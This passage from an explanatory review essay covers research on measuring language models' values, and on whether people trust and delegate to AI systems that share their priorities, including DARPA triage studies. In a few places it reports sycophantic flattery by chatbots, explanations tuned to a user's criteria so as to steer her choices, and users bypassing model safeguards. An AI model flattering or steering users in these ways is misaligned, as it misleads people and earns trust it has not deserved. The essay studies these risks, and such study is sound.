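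Dilemmas can also show whether a model ranks values consistently. *The Staircase of Ethics* (2025) used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen-Plus favoured tradition over conformity 70% of the time, and conformity over stimulation (novelty and excitement) 80% of the time. But they favoured tradition over stimulation only 50% of the time, when the figure should have been about 90% if each value had a fixed strength.

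The paper concludes that the models have no stable hierarchy of values. But the dilemmas that set tradition against stimulation may involve different stakes from the others. A consistent person might accept skipping a family dinner for a concert but not skipping a funeral, because missing the funeral is a greater breach of tradition. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) partly accounts for this. It uses everyday dilemmas from Reddit and calculates how often a model favours one value over another when both are at stake, overall and for each forum. A model might favour personal growth in questions about careers but connection with others in questions about parents, a difference that an overall figure would hide.

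### Values in real conversations

People's real requests to chatbots are less tidy than any set of dilemmas. For *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) took a random sample of 700,000 conversations that users had with Anthropic's Claude models in one week of February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended substantially on interpretation rather than fact. To protect users' privacy, they had other Claude models read the conversations and label any value that seemed to guide a reply, which produced 3,307 different labels. The most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%) and transparency (17.4%).

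Many of the other values depended on the subject. "Healthy boundaries" came up unusually often in advice about relationships, and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude's replies supported the user's values in about 43% of conversations and resisted them in about 5%. In more than a third, the user expressed no values. Strong resistance mostly occurred when people asked for harmful or unethical content. Claude expressed one of the user's own values about 20% of the time when its replies were supportive. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this was proper responsiveness or flattery.

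Unlike a survey, this method records what a system does with real users. It also found rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality", which helped identify conversations where users had probably bypassed the model's safeguards. Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time. But a Claude model may tend to find helpfulness in another Claude model's replies, and seeing the label could bias the reviewers in the same way.

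A list of values also omits how a system weighs them against each other, which is most of value compatibility. Two chatbots could both express "family bonds" and "personal autonomy" in their replies to the woman, yet one could advise her to give up her job and the other to keep it. To compare their trade-offs, researchers would have to record which value each chatbot prioritized when the two conflicted, and ask users whether they accepted the result.

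### Between a model's preferences and its behaviour

A model's stated and chosen values matter less if they don't guide what it does. In 2025, Shen and colleagues created ValueActionLens, which tests whether models choose actions that fit the values they state. The same year, Xu and colleagues found that models often endorse a position and then act inconsistently with it. In both cases the "action" is largely another answer to a question, so these tests compare two kinds of statement more than they compare statements with behavior.

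Mazeika and colleagues also asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. However, these choices were hypothetical and had no consequences.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model's preferences affect the quality of its work. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, so the preferences were coherent by the usual standard. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompt promised that if the piece won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome, such as saving a number of lives in some country. Each model wrote two versions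 of each piece, one for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other models, which did not see the promise, judged which version was better.

The version written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Other conditions did affect the quality of the work. The version written when the prompt urged the model to do its best won 76.8% of the time. The version written when the prize would pay for something plainly harmful won only 40.5% of the time against one with no sponsor.

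These results are evidence against the fear that a model will secretly do worse work for people whose lives it ranks low in its choices. They are weaker evidence that the preferences are unreal. A human translator who would rather save elephants than bees might also translate equally well for either cause, and the experiment had no human participants for comparison. It also tested how well a model works towards an outcome, not which outcome it picks when the choice is part of the job. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. A charity could therefore safely let a model translate its leaflets and still have reason to check its advice on where to send money.

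### Averages, groups and individuals

Comparing a model with a whole country can hide large disagreements within that country. Suppose the 60/30/10 split on caring for parents comes from two equal groups: villagers, who answer 90/10/0, and city dwellers, who answer 30/50/20. Model A, which answers 95/5/0, scores 0.775 with the country, but 0.975 with the villagers and 0.575 with the city dwellers. A model that answers 60/30/10 scores 1 with the country but only 0.8 with each group. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that national averages conceal such variation and use them as a simplification.

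Averaging also makes it hard to tell whether a model knows anything about a particular country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' descriptions of many countries with survey data on six dimensions of culture. Unlike the survey data, the descriptions were all very similar and lay near the middle of almost every dimension. A model could seem to match a country whose people hold middling views even if it had learned nothing specific about that country. The paper therefore corrects its scores for the tendency to converge on a global average.

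A model can match a group's distribution of answers perfectly and still often disagree with individual members. If a model gives the country's three answers at random in the proportions 60/30/10, it agrees with a randomly chosen person 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). A model that always says "a great deal" agrees with 60% of people, although its survey score is only 0.75. A developer may prefer the first model for simulating public opinion, but neither is much use to someone who wants advice that fits her own values.

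Advice of that kind requires data about individuals. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 people from many countries, who described their backgrounds and how they wanted language models to behave, then rated models' replies in conversation. The sample included groups that matched the British and American censuses. Each rating is linked to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can see who disagrees with whom instead of just averaging everyone's ratings. They can also compare what people said they wanted with the replies they rated highly.

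In Community Alignment, a successor that Lily Hong Zhang and colleagues released in 2025, people in five countries made almost 200,000 comparisons of model replies. In a separate survey of 15,000 people, the same team found that human preferences varied considerably more than the replies of 21 leading models. This limits what can be learned from ratings. If every reply tells the woman to put her father first, she can choose the kindest wording but cannot show that she disagrees. The team therefore had models generate deliberately different replies for people to compare.

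Fitting a system closely to each user also has drawbacks. Santurkar and colleagues warn that steering models towards a group's opinions could increase polarisation. They offer OpinionQA as a way to find out whose opinions a model represents, but caution that a high score can mean a match with racist views, and advise developers not to try to maximise it.

### Whether preferences are the right target

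Some critics think that preferences are the wrong thing to match, however accurately they are measured. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for this view in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, arguing that a preference records which option someone favours but not the reasons that make it worth favouring. Two women may both prefer to keep their fathers at home, one out of love and the other because she fears what the neighbours will say. A system that learned only the preference would still give them the same advice after the neighbours moved away, when the second woman's reason no longer applied.

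The second argument is that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that they cannot be measured on a single scale of utility, where a large enough gain makes up for any loss. The woman might judge that neither her career nor her father's comfort outweighs the other, and still be undecided if the job paid an extra thousand pounds. If the two had been exactly equal, the extra money would have settled the matter. Forced choices cannot show that she is undecided, because a model or a person has to pick something each time, and any hesitation counts as noise in the fitted utilities.

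Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone affected should have a say in negotiating them. People already judge professionals this way. A good social worker should set out the options fairly, look after the father's interests as well as the daughter's, and leave the decision to those who have to live with it, whether or not she shares her client's views about family duty. Such an adviser could be compatible with both a villager and a city dweller who disagree about almost everything.

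Defenders of preferences can reply that filling a role still requires knowing what people want. The social worker cannot set out the options well without asking what matters to the family. People also disagree about roles, since some clients want a frank recommendation and others would resent one. Negotiated standards depend on who takes part, and the father may be too ill to attend. The objection therefore seems stronger against treating preferences as the target than against using them as evidence. On that view, developers can still use OpinionQA and PRISM to find out what needs discussion.

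Surveys could also better capture people's considered judgement. In a deliberative poll, a method the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a random sample of people answer questions, discuss them with one another and with experts, and then answer again. Researchers could compare a model's answers with the second set. Mazeika and colleagues tried something similar by changing a model's utilities to match those of a simulated citizens' assembly, based on profiles from US census data. This reduced the model's political bias, but no actual citizens had deliberated or endorsed the result.

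Even a real assembly's answer could go out of date. McKinlay and colleagues define value alignment as an ongoing process, partly because autonomous systems may shape people's values, as X's feed did with some users' politics. If chatbots changed people's values by advising millions of families that home care is a duty, the models' survey scores would rise even though the models had not changed. Researchers would need to know why people had changed their minds before counting the rise as an improvement.

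## Whether people trust and use systems that match them

A system that matches its user is little use if she won't rely on it, and it can harm her if she relies on it too much. Researchers have studied which systems people say they prefer, whether people let those systems make decisions for them, and whether the decisions improve. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. For example, an investor might say she prefers software that shares her taste for risk, let it manage her savings, and end up poorer than she would have been with software she disliked.

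### Preference when accuracy is equal

In a paper arguing for AI that reasons as its users do, Keswani and colleagues surveyed 150 people in the US, leaving out eight who finished unusually quickly or slowly. Participants read about three kinds of AI. The first could not explain how it reached its outputs. The second explained its reasoning accurately, but that reasoning could feel foreign. The third also explained its reasoning accurately, and its designers had made it reason like a thoughtful, informed person. The survey asked participants to assume all three were equally accurate.

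Of the participants, 86.6% said they could imagine a scenario in which they would prefer the human-like AI. This includes anyone who would want it for only one purpose, such as romantic advice. The researchers also asked about 16 particular uses. A statistically significant majority chose human-like reasoning in five, including moral dilemmas, allocating scarce medical resources, bail decisions and choosing whom a missile should target. Participants showed some preference for machine-like reasoning in tasks such as fixing software and flagging credit card fraud. For forecasting the weather and scheduling meetings, they showed some preference for the AI that could not explain itself.

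The wording probably made people more likely to choose the human-like AI. Few would choose something foreign over the reasoning of "a thoughtful, informed person", and the result might have been closer if the survey had called the machine's reasoning careful and thorough. A thoughtful person may also reason differently from the user. When the researchers asked about AI that decides as the participant would with enough time and information, over a quarter of participants called this essential for self-driving cars and kidney allocation, and about another quarter called it very desirable.

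People did not want an exact copy of themselves, though. Over half also thought it essential or very desirable that the AI correct biases they would be prone to. When participants rated from 0 to 5 how much various qualities would increase their trust, correcting their biases scored 0.76 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones, while deciding as they would scored only 0.37 points higher.

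When participants ranked systems for the car and kidney decisions, they preferred human-like reasoning they could not modify to machine-like reasoning they could, so control was not their only reason for wanting similarity.

### Objections to building human-like reasoning

Keswani and colleagues respond to several objections, including the view of Korteling and colleagues that trust should rest on performance. They agree that accuracy is among the most important criteria, but reply that in some settings people want AI to think like them or would benefit if it did. The survey supports only the claim about what people want. A better reply is that some decisions, such as how to allocate kidneys, have no agreed right answer, so nobody can measure performance without first deciding whose values count. The survey's ranking questions defined accuracy as how well the AI's decisions matched the participant's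 own. The objection still holds for tasks such as weather forecasting.

Another objection is that human-like reasoning reduces accuracy. Keswani and colleagues see no principled reason why it must, and they cite the two-stage model of Cousins and colleagues, which predicted people's kidney decisions about as well as a weighted sum did. But the model's task was to predict what a person would choose, so imitating the person's method could hardly make it less accurate. The loss of accuracy can be large when the right answer doesn't depend on the person. Maia, the chess program that imitates human moves, scored 0% in ordinary games against Leela.

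Critics also doubt that one person can supply enough data to train a system. Keswani and colleagues suggest starting with narrow uses, where only a few features matter, and asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. They cite research showing that self-reports often measure attitudes better than indirect psychological tests do. But this doesn't show that people describe their reasoning accurately, and there is reason to doubt it, since the shoppers choosing stockings overlooked the effect of position on their choice. Their suggestion to start with narrow uses is more convincing, because a US military programme has already tuned AI systems to individual medics by measuring a few of their tendencies.

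### Delegating triage to a like-minded system

In the Moment, a programme run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), investigates whether people are more willing to delegate high-stakes decisions to a system aligned with them. The programme uses "trust" to mean willingness to delegate (Turek, 2024, *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*). It began with battlefield triage, where experts disagree and there is often no right answer.

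The researchers measure what they call decision-maker attributes, which are tendencies in how a person settles trade-offs. They have recently used four:

- merit focus, or how much a medic considers whether patients are to blame for what happened
- affiliation focus, or how much she favours patients from her own unit
- personal safety, or how much weight she gives to danger to herself
- search or stay, or how much she prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones she has found

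*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced triage scenarios to test whether a language model can take on a decision-maker's attributes, such as the weight they give to moral desert. Each choice in a scenario is labelled as high or low in an attribute. In an example from *ALIGN* (2025), a thief has worse injuries than the person who tried to stop him. The unaligned system treats the thief first because of his injuries. After a prompt tells the system to give moral desert a high weight, it treats the other person first and cites that person's greater "moral merit".

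Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes a method the company developed for the programme. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a distance calculation then picks the option closest to the medic's profile. Suppose two soldiers are hurt in a crash. The driver caused it and belongs to the medic's unit, while the passenger is blameless and belongs to another unit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model rates treating the driver first as 0.1 for merit and 0.9 for affiliation, and treating the passenger first as 0.9 and 0.1. (The example is invented, and it adds up the gaps between the ratings and the profile.)

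| | Merit focus | Affiliation focus | Distance to "driver first" | Distance to "passenger first" | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medic A | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3 | 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 | Passenger |
| Medic B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1.0 | Driver |

The two medics care about blame to a similar degree, but their systems treat different patients first. The match is in how they weigh outcomes, not in how they reason. For instance, a medic who uses affiliation only to break ties could not express that rule as a number between 0 and 1.

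### How far alignment predicts trust

*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of conference slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports the programme's main results from military medical staff. The researchers recruited 75 people, mostly combat medics, and report results for 64. They assessed each participant's attributes, then showed the participant decisions by AI systems that were tuned to match that profile as closely as possible, tuned to differ from it as much as possible, or not tuned at all. Participants rated their trust in each system. The alignment score relates a participant's decisions in the assessment to the AI's decisions, but the slides don't give a formula.

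The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 when the systems matched people on one attribute and 0.23 when they matched on several. A correlation of 0.23 means that alignment accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in trust. Yet when participants had to choose between the aligned system and the untuned one, they delegated to the aligned one 85% of the time.

These results are compatible because people differ in how much they trust any system. Suppose a wary medic rates the untuned system 1 and the aligned one 2, while a trusting medic rates them 4 and 5. Both would choose the aligned system, but alignment would account for only 10% of the variation in the four ratings, and the difference between the medics would account for the rest. A forced choice also counts slight and strong preferences equally, and it doesn't let a medic keep the decision for herself. The 85% therefore measures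 which system medics would pick if they had to delegate, not how often they would delegate.

The slides are weaker evidence than a peer-reviewed article. The 85% figure exactly matches the target Kitware gives for the programme's second phase, and two of the eight researchers named on the slides work for Kitware. Neither fact makes the result wrong, but a replication by a team outside the programme would be valuable.

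According to Keswani and colleagues, *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article from the same programme, found that both online participants and military triage experts were more likely to trust an AI and delegate to it if they thought it made decisions the way they would. Perceived similarity is an ambiguous measure, because people who already trust a system may assume that it thinks like them.

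Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, used a simpler score in a pilot study for the programme. They asked 263 civilians without medical training to make triage choices, then showed them a simulated decision-maker facing similar cases. The score was 1 if the decision-maker's choice matched the participant's and 0 if it was the opposite. When the choices matched, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. If half the participants would otherwise have agreed that the decision-maker was trustworthy, this would raise the share to about 65%. But the trust survey also included statements about whether the decision-maker's approach aligned with the participant's own, so part of the link may come from how trust was measured.

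In the study, trust was lower without explanations, but not significantly, and the estimated drop was larger when participants and the AI disagreed. These estimates don't support the abstract's claim that explanations helped most when participants already agreed with the AI.

In October 2025, UK medics took part in trials using the programme's methods at Colchester and Brize Norton. They made triage decisions on a desktop computer and in virtual reality, then reviewed the decisions of a supposed lead medic whose priorities matched or clashed with theirs. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI system. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, which the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory published in March 2026, gives no results.

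Hiding the fact that a decision-maker is an AI helps isolate the effect of shared priorities, but it leaves open whether medics would delegate to a system they knew was an AI. Smith and colleagues cite conflicting research on this. One study found that people prefer humans to machines for making life-and-death decisions, while another found that people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person.

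### When to delegate despite a mismatch

A medic could be right to choose a system that doesn't share all her priorities. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person should weigh a delegate's values against its accuracy and the actions available to it. Delegating one kind of problem can be the best choice even when values differ considerably, but delegating every kind requires a nearly perfect match.

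Suppose a medic working alone misjudges the injuries in 30 of every 100 cases. A like-minded system, which shares all her priorities, misjudges 25. A more skilful system misjudges only 5, but in 10 others it treats patients in an order she would reject. If she considers a wrong order as bad as a misjudged injury, the skilful system is better, with 15 bad cases instead of 25. If she considers it more than twice as bad, the like-minded system is better. The answer could also depend on what else each system can do, for example if only the skilful one could summon a helicopter.

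This helps explain why medics might tolerate one difference but not another. A medic may see little harm in a colleague taking slightly more personal risk, but may consider favouring one's own unit so wrong that no gain in skill makes up for it. An alignment score that weights both differences equally would not reflect this.

### Advice from similar and dissimilar machines

Studies of triage decisions with no right answer can show whether people delegate to an AI system, but not whether they get better decisions in any agreed sense. McVay and de Visser (2025), in *Challenges and Choices when Evaluating Alignment in Human-AI Systems*, call for evaluations of whether aligned systems are better, as well as whether people trust them more. Accuracy is easier to study in tasks with known answers.

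*Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines* (Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, 2022) used three tasks, in which participants judged whether a person in a photograph was over 21, whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet the other person again. The first 305 of the 901 participants answered without help, which showed the researchers which questions people found hard.

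The researchers then created 18 simulated decision aids by changing some of the correct answers to wrong ones. In each task, one kind of aid failed on the questions people found hardest, another failed on the easiest questions, and a third failed at random. Each kind came in two versions, one as accurate as a majority vote of the first group (60% to 76%) and one with 84% accuracy. This design separated the effect of making mistakes similar to people's from the effect of accuracy.

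The other 596 people answered 50 questions each. For each question, they gave an answer, saw the aid's advice and then gave a final answer. For the first 25 questions, they were also told whether they and the aid had been right, so they could learn the aid's weaknesses. For the last 25, they got no feedback but earned ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one.

| | Aid with human-like errors | Aid that failed on easy questions |
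|---|---|---|
| Aid contradicted the person's first answer | 26% of decisions | 57% of decisions |
| Person then followed the aid | 43% of the time | 26% of the time |
| Answers changed to match the aid | 11% of decisions | 15% of decisions |
| Opposing advice followed when it was right | 47% | 36% |
| Opposing advice followed when it was wrong | 34% | 12% |

(The last two rows are calculated from the study's regression model.)

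People were more willing to change their minds for an aid with human-like errors, but that aid usually agreed with them, so they had fewer occasions to do so. They changed more answers overall with the dissimilar aid. It also improved their final accuracy slightly more, though the difference was barely statistically significant.

People were much more likely to follow bad advice from the human-like aid, but this may be partly because the two kinds of aid failed on different questions. The human-like aid gave bad advice on hard questions, where even someone with the right answer may be unsure, while the other aid gave it on easy questions, where most people are confident. The analysis allowed for differences between questions, but the two kinds of aid never failed on the same one, so it can't fully separate trust in the aid from doubt about the answer.

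Participants also rated the human-like aids as more useful, more predictable and about 6% more accurate than the dissimilar ones. The researchers had made the aids equally accurate, so the belief about accuracy was false. The belief about predictability is more plausible, but Grgić-Hlača and colleagues didn't test how well people could predict the advice, which would have measured cognitive compatibility more directly.

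The participants were not experts, and real systems seldom fail only on the hardest or only the easiest questions. A judge using a risk score might react differently to an unfamiliar mistake, especially if she never learned whether her earlier decisions were right.

### Different strengths and the limits of combining them

The small gain from dissimilar aids is surprising given how much they could have helped. Suppose a person and an aid are each right on 60 of 100 questions. If they are right on the same 60, the person will score 60 however she uses the advice. If the aid is right on the 40 she gets wrong and on only 20 of those she gets right, she could score anywhere from 20 to 100, depending on whose answer she chooses when they disagree. Complementarity therefore raises the best possible result and lowers the worst. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people with human-like aids came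 closer to their best possible result.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues covered 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (by 0.23 standard deviations). Combinations tended to fall short of the better one in tasks that involved making decisions, and did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. They tended to outperform both where people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone where the AI was better.

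One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to ignore advice. The result shows that giving a person an AI with different strengths is often not enough. It doesn't show that human-like systems make better partners, because the analysis didn't group systems by how similar their errors were to people's. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are weaker evidence about recent general models, which can discuss a disagreement with the user instead of just showing an answer.

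Another approach is to divide the work between the person and the system. In 2025, Sophie Greenwood and colleagues developed a theory of how to design a system for a person who chooses whether to delegate each case to it. They assume that she groups cases by what she can observe and treats all cases in a group alike. They show that the best system for her can be very different from the system that performs best alone.

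Suppose half of a medic's patients have blast injuries and the other half have injuries from falls. She makes the right decision for 50% of the blast patients and 90% of the fall patients.

| | Right on blast injuries | Right on falls | System alone | Medic keeps the falls and hands over the blast injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist system | 60% | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Specialist system | 75% | 60% | 67.5% | 82.5% |

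A designer who tests the systems without the medic would choose the generalist, although the specialist makes the better partner. The specialist's weakness with falls does no harm as long as the medic knows about it and handles those cases personally.

Designing a system to specialize in some categories of cases is harder when its accuracy depends on something the user can't observe. Suppose the specialist system is right on 95% of blast injuries with internal bleeding and 55% of those without, and the two are equally common. A user who can't detect the bleeding has to hand over both kinds or neither, and if she hands over both, the system will be right 75% of the time. Designers therefore need to know which differences the user can see when they decide which cases to improve.

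Greenwood and colleagues show that finding the best delegate is computationally hard in general, though efficient methods exist for some broad classes of problem. They also simulated a designer who repeatedly updates a system to suit the cases users hand over. This didn't always produce the best possible delegate, but the resulting system often performed quite well.

For this division of labour to work, the medic needs to know where the system is better than she is, but the system doesn't need to think as she does. A match may still help persuade her to hand anything over, as in the reliance rule of Amin and colleagues, but she benefits only if the system's agreement with her on familiar cases is a good guide to its quality on unfamiliar ones.

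### Trust that a match has not earned

Agreement is often a poor guide to quality. People in the advice experiment wrongly believed that human-like aids were more accurate. Keswani and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which dermatologists trusted an AI system for diagnosing melanoma more when its explanations overlapped more with their own. Such overlap is some evidence that the system is right if the dermatologist's reasons are good, but it gives her false reassurance if she and the system overlook the same sign.

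A developer could also exploit the effect. Yang, Kagawa and Baba (2026) warn in *Do User-Aligned Explanations Steer Human Decisions?* that explanations matched to a user's criteria can steer her choices, especially when they are plausible but inaccurate. For example, a property website could learn that a buyer cares most about schools, then recommend the flat that earns the site the highest commission and explain the choice by praising the local school. The explanation would match the buyer's priority, although the website had chosen the flat for its commission. Sycophantic chatbots can similarly win trust by agreeing with the user.

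People may also trust AI too much even when it doesn't match them. In 2024, Colin Holbrook and colleagues reported experiments where people decided whether to kill targets in simulated drone strikes. When a robot disagreed with a decision, participants usually reversed it, although the robot's advice was random. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that AI designed to serve people's goals will often need to estimate such overtrust and counter it. Countering overtrust is in tension with In the Moment's aim of increasing the preference for aligned systems, because a system that made medics more cautious about delegating might look worse in the results.

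The programme is partly defensible because, where no answer is right, sharing the medic's priorities is part of what makes a system a good delegate for her, so some of her trust in a matching system is justified. But a system can share her priorities and still misread a pulse. Researchers could test for unjustified trust by varying alignment and medical skill separately. If medics delegated as readily to an aligned system that misjudged injuries as to one that didn't, they would be overlooking the lack of skill because of the match. The experiment should also include a skilful system with different priorities, to see whether medics would reject it even when it could save more of the patients they wanted to save.

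The worry is greatest when the user and the system both favour the user's own unit. Some medics refuse to delegate to a colleague who favours his own group, but that protects patients only if the medic disapproves of favouritism. Medic B, who favours her own unit, has no such reason to object to a system that treats the driver first, and the match may make her more willing to use it. McVay and colleagues report one trust correlation for all the single attributes combined, so it is unclear whether matching on affiliation raises trust as much as matching on the others. But the tuned systems did match people on this attribute better than the untuned ones did, so copying a person's favouritism is technically possible.

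The passenger has no say in whether Medic B and her system agree. The First Geneva Convention allows medics to treat some of the wounded before others only for urgent medical reasons. This rule doesn't settle who goes first when needs are equally urgent, and Dstl describes the injuries in its affiliation scenarios as comparable. But the rule would rule out copying a medic who treats her own unit first when someone else is in greater danger. It also counts against the system in *ALIGN* that passes over the more seriously injured thief.

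Designers could restrict which attributes a system copies. If they removed affiliation from Medic B's profile, only merit would count. Her system would then be 0.5 away from treating the driver first and 0.3 away from treating the passenger first, so it would choose the passenger. Medic B might be less willing to delegate to it, and the change would look like a failure in an evaluation that measured only delegation.

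## Whether thinking like a person leads to valuing like one

The researchers who tuned triage systems to medics copied how the medics weigh outcomes but not how they reason. This assumes that values can be separated from thinking, which some researchers doubt. One claim is that human-like thinking is necessary for human values, because a system must share people's concepts before it can share their values. Another is that human-like thinking is sufficient for human values, or at least makes them more likely. Either claim could be true without the other.

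### The argument that concepts come first

In their 2023 paper on concepts as a prerequisite for shared values, Rane and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. People value things as they conceive of them.
2. Their behaviour therefore reflects both what they value and how they see the situation. A learner that is wrong about how someone sees the situation will misread what her behaviour shows about her values.
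3. So a learner has to get her concepts right before it can learn her values.

In the paper's main example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard, which she could reach by cutting through an unlocked building. She doesn't realise the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she considered both options will conclude that she prefers fast food.

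Watching Alice longer may not correct the mistake. Suppose she buys coffee in three neighbourhoods. In the first, the bakery and the restaurant are both on the street, and she chooses the bakery. In the other two, the bakery is in a courtyard like the one above, and she chooses the restaurant. Suppose also that she picks her favourite 90% of the time when she thinks she can reach both. The table shows how probable each choice is under four descriptions of her (the numbers are invented).

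| Alice | Bakery, on the street | Restaurant | Restaurant | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the bakery, knows the shortcuts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Prefers the bakery, doesn't know them | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Prefers the restaurant, knows the shortcuts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| Prefers the restaurant, doesn't know them | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows the shortcuts compares only the first and third rows and is 90% sure that she prefers the restaurant (0.081 out of 0.09). An observer who initially treats all four rows as equally likely is 83% sure that she prefers the bakery (0.909 out of 1.09).

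Rane and colleagues found the same pattern with inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers rewards from behaviour. Their mazes had solid-looking blocks that a walker could pass through at pale squares called notches. When a simulated walker hadn't noticed the notches, the standard program inferred the wrong preference with high confidence. A program that also inferred what the walker had noticed got the preference right, even though the walker had reached the preferred goal in only one maze out of three.

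The paper also derives a limit on how far apart the results of the two approaches can be:

limit = largest reward × mismatch × γ / (1 − γ)²

Here the mismatch is the largest difference between what an action really leads to and what the person expects, and γ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The last factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so a small misunderstanding can do much more harm in a task where distant rewards matter. The formula gives an upper limit, and the actual loss may be far smaller.

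To see whether people make allowances for what others know, the researchers showed the same paths to 100 participants. They asked whether each walker realised that the notches were open and whether the walker preferred the pink goal to the yellow one. In three of the four scenarios, 98% or 99% of participants identified the preference correctly. In the hard one, where the walker preferred a goal that was usually out of reach without the notches, 70% did. Participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the program that modelled the walker's view and at 0.76 with those of the standard program, but each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions had told participants that some people might overlook the notches and think a goal was inaccessible, so we can't tell how many would have thought of this themselves.

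The successful program had the notches on its map but allowed for a walker who had missed them. A program without the notches on its map could also have inferred the right preference, but it could not have pointed out the shortcut. The experiment therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one in the paper's title: a system that learns values from behaviour must be able to represent the person's concepts, whether or not it uses them itself.

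That requirement can still be hard to meet. The researchers knew which misunderstanding was possible in the mazes and built it into the program, but they acknowledge that real settings have countless more features. Suppose a woman refuses £500 for her grandmother's clock, though similar clocks sell for £50. A learner that can't distinguish an heirloom from any other clock might conclude that she loves clocks and recommend another one.

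An AI system with good values can also cause harm if it lacks the concepts it needs to apply them. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane and colleagues mention a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian because, in their account, it had no concept of someone crossing a street away from a crosswalk. Even a car designed to prioritise pedestrians' lives can hit someone it doesn't recognise as a pedestrian.

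### Learning values from human-like similarities

Even if shared concepts aren't necessary, they might make values easier to learn. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) tested this in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, using 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. They asked 200 people how similar pairs of actions were. Another 200 rated the actions from 0 to 100 on one of ten qualities, including morality, fairness and loyalty.

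A simple learning program then had to choose actions that people rated highly. On each of 1,000 turns, it picked one of ten actions and received a reward close to people's average rating of that action. It learned from 25 of the actions, then chose among the other 25 without further learning. Apart from the rewards, its only information was a fixed table from one of 20 language models, showing how similar the actions were to one another.

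A simplified example with invented similarities shows why the table matters. Suppose the program has learned that stealing the quarter scores 5 and paying for the coffee scores 85. It predicts a score for refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride by averaging the two known scores, weighted by similarity. Most people would find the refusal much more like the theft. With weights of 0.8 for the theft and 0.2 for the coffee, the prediction is 21. A model that groups actions by whether they mention buying something might reverse the weights. The prediction would then be 69, and the program might refuse to pay the driver.

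The program generally earned more when its table was closer to people's. For morality, the rank correlation between this match and the average reward was 0.36 while the program was learning and 0.63 on the new actions. The difference makes sense because feedback can correct the program's wrong guesses during learning, but on new actions it has only the similarities to rely on. The correlation on new actions was positive for nine of the ten qualities. The exception was an action's difficulty, perhaps because that varies so much from person to person.

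While learning about morality, programs with a closer match took slightly more actions rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues explain that many of these were rated only just below 50, and that the same programs took far fewer severely bad actions. The advantage of using people's own similarities was much clearer in a comparison with a table based only on the length of each description. The program took about 18 bad actions in 1,000 turns on the new set with people's similarities, and about 438 with the length-based table.

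Wynn and colleagues used the same table of human similarity judgments for all ten qualities, which limits what the result can show about values. If they had reversed the morality ratings, so that theft scored 95 and honesty 5, the same table would presumably have helped the program learn those values about as quickly. Human-like concepts help a system learn what its teachers reward, and Wynn and colleagues call them helpful but not sufficient.

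A close match with people's similarity ratings may not be necessary for moral behavior either. The researchers also had nine language models play the game in words, and most took fewer than one immoral action on average. One of them was GPT-4. Its similarity ratings were closer to people's than those of any other model in the study, but the correlation was only 0.40. Developers had already trained these models extensively on human preferences, so the models may have learned the moral judgments directly. The similarity table probably matters most for a learner that starts with little other information.

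### Respecting values without sharing concepts

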